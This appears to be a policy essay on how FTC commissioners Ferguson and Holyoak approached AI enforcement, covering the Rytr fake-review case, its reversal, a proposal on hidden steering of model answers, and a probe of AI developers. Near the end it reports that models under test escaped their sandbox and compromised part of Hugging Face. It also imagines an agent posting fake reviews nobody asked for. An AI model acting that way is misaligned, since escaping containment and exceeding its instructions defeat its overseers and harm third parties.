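In the Wyndham case, according to Inside Privacy, the appeals court held that the FTC's earlier enforcement actions could help companies gauge whether they might be liable. If courts expect companies to learn from such actions, a weak theory in a settlement can influence firms that never had a chance to contest it. The FTC told commenters that its case against the AI tool was narrow, but only in December, nearly three months after it published a complaint alleging that the feature had almost no legitimate use.

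Holyoak's objection applies to settlements based on new legal theories. In those cases, the FTC can either test the theory in litigation or explain its limits when it announces the case. She doesn't object to settlements in general, and had voted for others on the same day.

### Ferguson's reasons for holding back

Ferguson also argued that the case was not in the public interest, partly because the agency was moving too early. Generative AI was impressive but new, he wrote, and neither its critics nor its enthusiasts really understood what it could become. He took that ignorance as "a reason to stay our hand". Congress had told the FTC to enforce the law against unfairness and deception but had not given it power to regulate AI. He did not object to ordinary enforcement that happened to catch conduct involving AI, and he supported the case against DoNotPay, the seller of the "robot lawyer".

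This is a sensible warning against using one small case to make policy for a whole technology, but a less convincing reason to drop this case. The FTC can judge whether a review generator helps people cheat without knowing whether AI will match the human mind. It also charged Rytr under a law that applies to any business, and could have brought the same two charges against a firm that paid people to invent customer reviews. So the claim that the agency was bending the law "to get at AI" depends on Ferguson's earlier argument that it misread the law. Consumer Reports drew the opposite lesson about timing from the web and social media. It argued that policymakers held off in those cases and then spent years trying to add protections to established businesses.

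Second, Ferguson argued that restricting a tool that helps people write raises a free-speech problem. He cited the paper-and-ink case and *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976), in which the Supreme Court struck down limits on political spending because mass political communication costs money.

Consumer Reports replied that there is no constitutional right to deceive consumers, and that the FTC was pursuing Rytr because the most obvious use of its feature was illegal. Both positions are sound but incomplete. The government can punish a fraudulent review, but drafting an honest one is lawful speech, and the order took the tool away from honest and dishonest users alike. Ferguson could have added that the order restricted one kind of writing and left 42 other options alone, since courts tend to distrust rules that depend on what people are writing about. But the government has more latitude to regulate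 commercial speech, and the cases Ferguson cited were about political campaigns and newspapers, not software that makes up a customer's experience.

In January 2025, Ferguson made a similar First Amendment objection to an FTC complaint about Snap's My AI chatbot (Ferguson, 2025, *Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*). He had not taken part in the vote, and he gave no detailed argument because the complaint was still confidential.

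### Is there evidence of a chill?

Both dissenters predicted that the case would discourage innovation. Holyoak wrote that it "will likely undermine innovation in the AI space", and Ferguson that it risked "strangling a potentially revolutionary technology in its cradle". Neither cited a study, a fall in investment or a company that had delayed or withdrawn a product because of the FTC. Holyoak's footnotes on this point mainly cite her own earlier statements. The only withdrawn feature either dissent mentions is Rytr's, and neither explains why the company withdrew it. SIIA, whose members build AI systems, warned of a "chilling effect" on the whole industry but gave no examples.

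The prediction that the case would damage innovation is still plausible. A small company that can't afford to litigate may well drop a feature that resembles one the FTC has banned, and products that never launch are hard to count. But fake reviews are also hard to trace once posted, and Holyoak did not accept that as an excuse for the FTC's lack of evidence. She can partly defend this double standard, because the statute requires the agency to establish likely injury and doesn't require a dissenter to prove anything. That defence works for the legal question of whether Rytr acted unfairly, but it doesn't establish whether the case damaged innovation, or how much.

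When the FTC set the order aside in December 2025, it reasoned that Rytr had not violated Section 5, and that the order therefore protected nobody and "accordingly" placed an undue burden on AI innovation. The FTC offered no data to show that burden. By its reasoning, an order with no legal basis would burden innovation even if no developer had ever changed a product because of it.

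## How did they want the FTC to police AI, and what happened once they were in charge?

Eight days before the FTC announced the Rytr case, Holyoak (2024) gave a keynote speech, *A Path Forward on Privacy, Advertising, and AI*, for the National Advertising Division, an advertising self-regulation body. In it, she described how she thought the agency should handle AI. She returned to the subject in two speeches in 2025, after Ferguson had become chairman.

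### Stay within the statute

Holyoak started from the view that commissioners must not follow their own policy preferences where Congress has not authorized them to act. Her clearest example came from outside AI. The FTC had amended a rule about breaches of "personal health records", and she read the new wording as covering petrol stations and convenience stores that sold Advil or Band-Aids. She objected to reading the law so broadly that it had no clear limit. Ferguson had the same objection to a theory of Rytr's liability that might also apply to pencils.

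She also thought the agency was in effect making rules without going through the rulemaking process. It had mailed standard notices about unlawful practices to hundreds of companies, then settled cases on the basis that receiving a notice gave a company "actual knowledge" that its conduct was illegal. Some of the notices summarized cases from the 1940s that had little in common with what the recipient was doing.

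Her reasons were partly constitutional, since Congress makes the laws, and partly practical. She argued that an agency that departs from the balance Congress struck is more likely to make mistakes, and that Congress may then refuse it new powers or money. In a footnote, she recalled an earlier period of ambitious FTC rulemaking, after which Congress let the agency's funding lapse and it shut down for several days.

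Holyoak still saw a substantial role for the FTC. She rejected a "crabbed view of harm" and listed injuries the agency might address, including identity theft, exposing a child to predators, and cutting people off from banks or online platforms because of their politics or religion. The last item is surprising, given how wary she was of stretching the statute. She said only that such conduct "may" be or stem from an unfair or deceptive practice, but its inclusion shows that a commitment to staying within the law doesn't by itself determine how broadly a commissioner will read it.

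### Evidence before guardrails

Holyoak understood the appeal of "guardrails" for AI, but thought an agency acting without rigorous evidence would probably get them wrong, reducing innovation and hurting the consumers it meant to protect. She said "the Commission is not Congress," but she would vigorously enforce any rules for AI that Congress gave the FTC.

Holyoak warned against "salience bias", the habit of assuming that a few highly visible problems indicate larger ones. The FTC Act already guards against this by requiring the agency to have reason to believe that an unfair or deceptive practice is "prevalent" before it proposes a trade rule. She wanted the agency to learn about AI through research, workshops, targeted enforcement and studies under section 6(b) of the Act, which lets it order companies to supply information about a market. Since an enforcement case needs evidence to begin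 with, she presumably meant that investigating particular companies turns up facts about an industry.

Seven months later, Holyoak (2025), in *Privacy Enforcement Priorities for the Digital Economy*, put more weight on predictability. She said the FTC should apply Section 5 but "avoid stretching" it, and should base unfairness claims on sound economics and reliable empirical research. She promised that under Ferguson the agency would not hamper AI with "misguided enforcement actions", citing the two Rytr dissents in a footnote.

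The speech also gives an example of the research she had in mind. If the government required companies to get users' consent before collecting data that might train an AI model, the rule would apply to every company equally, but people might agree more readily when a large, familiar company asked. A privacy measure could then end up protecting the dominant firms. Holyoak wanted the FTC's economists to find out whether this would happen.

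Holyoak's desire for predictability is in slight tension with her dislike of rules. Without a rule, companies learn what they may not do from a case brought after one of them has done it, rather than in advance. She could reconcile these views by bringing only cases that fit settled doctrine, and her objections to the Rytr complaint suggest she wanted this. The FTC would then have to wait for Congress to act before it could address a harm that fits no existing doctrine.

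### What they would punish

Holyoak did want the FTC to pursue fraud, both by people who use AI to deceive and by people who make false claims about AI.

Holyoak used voice cloning as her example of an AI tool that fraudsters use. It can restore the voice of someone who has lost theirs through illness, or let a scammer pose as a victim's relative. The FTC had held a contest for ways to counter the scams, and some of the winners used AI to tell real voices from synthetic ones. She praised this approach because it targeted the misuse without taking the technology off the market.

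As an example of false claims about AI, she cited the FTC's case against FBA Machine, which had promised enormous returns to people who invested in AI-powered online stores. The agency said customers lost money and went into debt.

The case against DoNotPay, which sold a "robot lawyer", is similar to that one. Holyoak voted for it and wrote a concurring statement, which Khan joined. The FTC accused DoNotPay of deceiving its own customers about what its product could do. The FTC didn't have to hold the company responsible for a third party's conduct, so the argument over what a supplier must know about its customers never came up.

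The contrast between DoNotPay and Rytr is clear enough to guide a company's lawyers, which counts in favour of the commissioners' approach. But the approach protects people who buy AI much better than people affected by how the buyers use it. A shopper who reads a fake review has usually bought nothing from the company whose software wrote it. Ferguson and Holyoak wanted the FTC to pursue whoever posted the review, and both had voted for the rule that makes this easier. They said less about what to do when thousands of small businesses post fakes and the agency can't find them.

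### Watching for monopolies

In her third speech, *Antitrust and AI*, Holyoak (2025) said the market for foundation models (large models that developers adapt to many tasks) was fiercely competitive but might not stay that way. The models were expensive to build, chips and talented engineers were scarce, and the more developers a model attracted, the more appealing it became to everyone else. To her knowledge, nobody was making a profit from foundation models alone. She expected investors to tire of the losses eventually, which would push the market towards a few large firms.

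She wanted the agency to watch for a strategy that economists call "open early/closed late". In this strategy, a company offers developers cheap access to its model, waits until they have built their products on it, and then raises the price or restricts access. She thought AI was clearly in the open phase.

Even so, she did not propose a rule. She described the FTC and the Justice Department as "antitrust enforcers, not regulators". If the government tried to decide how many AI companies there should be, or what they should charge, she thought it would probably reduce innovation and let a foreign firm take the market. In her view, a company that won by making a better product had done nothing wrong, but the FTC should step in if it won by shutting out its rivals.

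Holyoak was asking the agency only to pay attention, and her forecasts were a good reason to do that, even though she distrusted speculation. According to Zweifel-Keegan in *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem*, Ferguson had objected five months earlier to part of an FTC staff report on AI partnerships because the staff had speculated about effects on competition.

### Undoing the Rytr order

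The FTC voted 2-0 to set aside the Rytr order on 22 December 2025, fifteen months after Ferguson and Holyoak had dissented in the case. Holyoak had since left, and Ferguson and Mark Meador were the only commissioners.

The FTC revisited its Rytr order in response to the White House's AI action plan, which President Trump had called for in a January 2025 executive order. The plan, published that July, told the FTC to review its final orders, consent decrees and injunctions and, where appropriate, seek to change or cancel any that "unduly burden AI innovation". The FTC Act lets the commission set aside its own order when the public interest requires it. The commission would normally have to tell the company why and allow thirty days for an answer, but Rytr consented and waived the procedure.

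The FTC then adopted the dissenters' reading of the law. It wrote that courts and the commission had recognized "at least three" uses of the means and instrumentalities doctrine. The three it listed were much the same as Ferguson's: deceptive marketing material, inherently deceptive products, and products whose supplier knows or has reason to know that the customer will use them to break the law.

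The agency found that the Rytr complaint fit none of the three, although the words "at least" allow for a fourth. It quoted Ferguson's list of pencils, typewriters and billboards, and cited both dissents on the complaint's failure to allege that Rytr knew of any violation. It agreed with Holyoak on unfairness, finding that the complaint did not adequately allege that injury was likely or that it outweighed the tool's benefits.

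Some of the FTC's reasoning is thin. The agency wrote that the complaint acknowledged honest uses, citing its description of a tool that produced "genuine-sounding, detailed reviews quickly and with little user effort", but the 2024 majority surely meant that as a description of the problem. The agency also went from finding that the complaint "failed to plead a violation" to stating that Rytr's services "did not violate" the law. That is a much larger claim, since a badly drafted complaint can be about a real offence. The FTC presumably still had its investigation file, but it did not say whether anything in it showed that Rytr's staff knew about the fake reviews.

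Holyoak had complained that settlements let the agency advance legal theories that no court has tested. No court tested the reversal either, because the agency and the company agreed on it and no one argued the other side.

In the months that followed, the FTC's officials mostly talked as Holyoak had. DiResta's *Where the FTC Stands on AI* (2026) concluded in February that the agency had no immediate plans for AI-specific rules and was pursuing bad actors rather than the technology they used. Meador told a privacy conference that he preferred to address harm case by case, according to Katten's *Key Takeaways from the 2026 IAPP Global Privacy Summit* (2026). *FTC Oversight Hearing* (2026), a law firm's summary of Ferguson's testimony to Congress, predicted that the FTC would keep to its existing powers and fit its remedies to actual harm. Mufarrige, who heads the FTC's consumer protection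 bureau, said in a speech that the agency should understand costs and benefits whether it was going to court or writing "a rule or policy".

### A warning about steered answers

The FTC's *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), issued on 1 July, concerns AI companies that steer their models' answers without telling users. According to Inside Privacy's *FTC Seeks Comment on Proposed Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy* (2026), an executive order had directed the agency to explain how Section 5 applies when developers alter outputs because of state law. The FTC used Colorado's Artificial Intelligence Act as its main example and said that hidden steering could be deceptive even if the company was trying to comply with such a law.

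The argument is that AI companies have spent years telling people, directly and by implication, that their products give the best answers they can. Frankfurt Kurnit's *FTC Seeks Comment on AI Accuracy Policy Statement* (2026) notes that the FTC took examples from the companies' own marketing. Users therefore expect a model to aim for accuracy, within its technical limits. If the company has secretly given it another aim, such as an ideological one, the answers don't match what users were led to expect.

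A company can avoid the problem through disclosure, but it would have to tell users repeatedly, clearly and conspicuously that its system puts certain objectives ahead of what they asked for, according to Reed Smith's *FTC proposes policy prohibiting deceptive steering of AI products and services* (2026). A line in the terms of service probably won't be enough.

The FTC named no consumer whom steering had deceived, though Ferguson and Holyoak had faulted the Rytr complaint for not producing a single posted review. The agency began with what a company "might be tempted" to do, and in its announcement it referred to concerns that companies "may be manipulating" their systems. By the standard of Holyoak's 2024 speech, this looks like a guardrail put up before there was evidence to support it.

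The best reply is that the proposal covers what developers say about their own products. That makes it similar to the DoNotPay case, where the company is the speaker and its user is the person misled. Ferguson accepted in his dissent that the test for deception has never required an actual victim. The proposal is also more predictable than the Rytr settlement, because companies could read and comment on the theory before anyone was accused.

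The reply addresses the legal objection but not the one about evidence. A promise of useful and accurate answers is much vaguer than the fairly specific claim in DoNotPay's advertising. A survey could test whether people take that promise to mean that a developer has made no adjustments for bias or safety. Ferguson's free-speech objection to the Rytr order could also apply, since an AI company might argue that how its model discusses politics is protected expression.

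BCLP's *Ctrl Alt Deceive* (2026) points out that a policy statement is normally the least binding kind of guidance an agency gives, and the firm found it curious that the FTC had asked for comments on one. The comment period ended on 31 July. The statement was a proposal, and even a final version would carry no penalties until the FTC brought a case.

### The inquiry into OpenAI and Anthropic

Walker (2026) reported on 30 September, in *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs*, that an FTC spokesperson had confirmed an investigation of OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies over potential risks from their products. The investigation had begun before OpenAI disclosed in July that models it was testing had escaped their sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain them, and compromised part of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

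METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models for dangerous behaviour, may be more of a witness than a suspect. *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* (Capelouto and Gold, 2026) lists it alongside the two developers. But according to *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026), the FTC sent its first demands for documents, on 14 October, only to OpenAI and Anthropic, and planned to approach third-party organisations later.

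Each demand was more than fifty pages long and covered security incidents, safeguards, privacy policies and marketing materials. The request for marketing materials suggests that the FTC is considering a deception case over what the companies told users about safety. The agency might also use the voluntary commitments leading developers made at the White House on 29 September. Zweifel-Keegan argues that the FTC can enforce them, and a case over a broken public promise would at least rest on the company's own statement.

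The FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives on 26 October, the day the company began pitching its shares to investors (Curi, 2026, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*). Anthropic had warned investors that it would probably continue to face disproportionate government scrutiny, and the administration's focus on the company during the investigation seemed to Curi to confirm this. The FTC's spokesperson said that individuals at other AI companies had also received demands, but did not name them.

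An investigation gathers evidence about incidents that really happened, so it fits Holyoak's advice better than the steering proposal does. Ferguson also remained sceptical of new rules. He doubted the sincerity of AI companies that wanted safety regulation while also seeking antitrust exemptions to let them agree to limit development, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. He suspected the leading firms of wanting a regulatory "moat" to keep smaller competitors out, much as Holyoak had warned that regulation can entrench companies big enough to afford it.

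Ferguson now seems willing to go further with existing law than he was in 2024, when he stressed that Congress had given the FTC no power to regulate AI. Curi reports that he has echoed the view that companies shouldn't release unsafe AI systems. Under Section 5, the agency can punish a company for lying about safety or causing unfair injury, but it can't approve or refuse a release in advance.

### Who answers for an AI agent?

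AI agents are systems that carry out tasks on someone's behalf. At a Reuters event on 25 September, Ferguson said a business that uses one cannot abdicate responsibility when something goes wrong, according to PYMNTS's *FTC Chair Says Companies Cannot Blame AI Agents for Their Actions* (2026). He objected to talking about agents as if they were people because it could help companies escape blame. "If someone tells a tool to do something, and the tool does it," he said, nobody would ask what to do about the tool.

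This position is consistent with Ferguson's refusal to hold Rytr responsible for its software. In both, AI is a tool and the person who uses it is responsible. Rytr's users were its customers, who decided what to do with the drafts. When OpenAI runs its own agents in its own test, OpenAI is the user, so there is no customer to blame and the FTC would not need the doctrine of means and instrumentalities.

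The word "tells" makes such a case difficult, because the models that attacked Hugging Face had escaped their sandbox, so OpenAI presumably had not told them to do it. The FTC would have to base its case on the company's failure to contain a foreseeable danger, as in the unfairness cases against Wyndham and Qchex. It would also have to show substantial injury to consumers, and Hugging Face is a business. But it would not have to prove that OpenAI meant any harm, which gives it an advantage over prosecutors. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, told a Senate subcommittee that hacking laws are poorly suited to agents. Zweifel-Keegan points out that the main federal hacking law applies to a person who "intentionally" gains access.

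Responsibility is harder still to assign when a customer runs an agent that someone else built. Suppose a garage door company tells an agent to improve its online ratings, and the agent writes and posts fifty fake reviews. Under Ferguson's remark, the garage door company is responsible, and the developer is in roughly the same position as Rytr. But both dissenters defended Rytr partly because a person would read each draft, correct it and decide whether to post it. Nobody does that here. The company's instruction could have been carried out honestly, but the agent used a dishonest method that the company hadn't asked for. A pencil can't do that, so Ferguson's pencil comparison, which worked well in 2024, doesn't help the developer much.

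Ferguson's answer seems to be better records. Zweifel-Keegan quotes him as saying that "audit trails tell the real story", and infers that companies will need logs of who authorized a task, what permissions they gave and what limits applied. Those logs would help the FTC distinguish customers who asked for fake reviews from those who didn't. They might also give a developer that keeps them reason to know what its customers' agents are doing.
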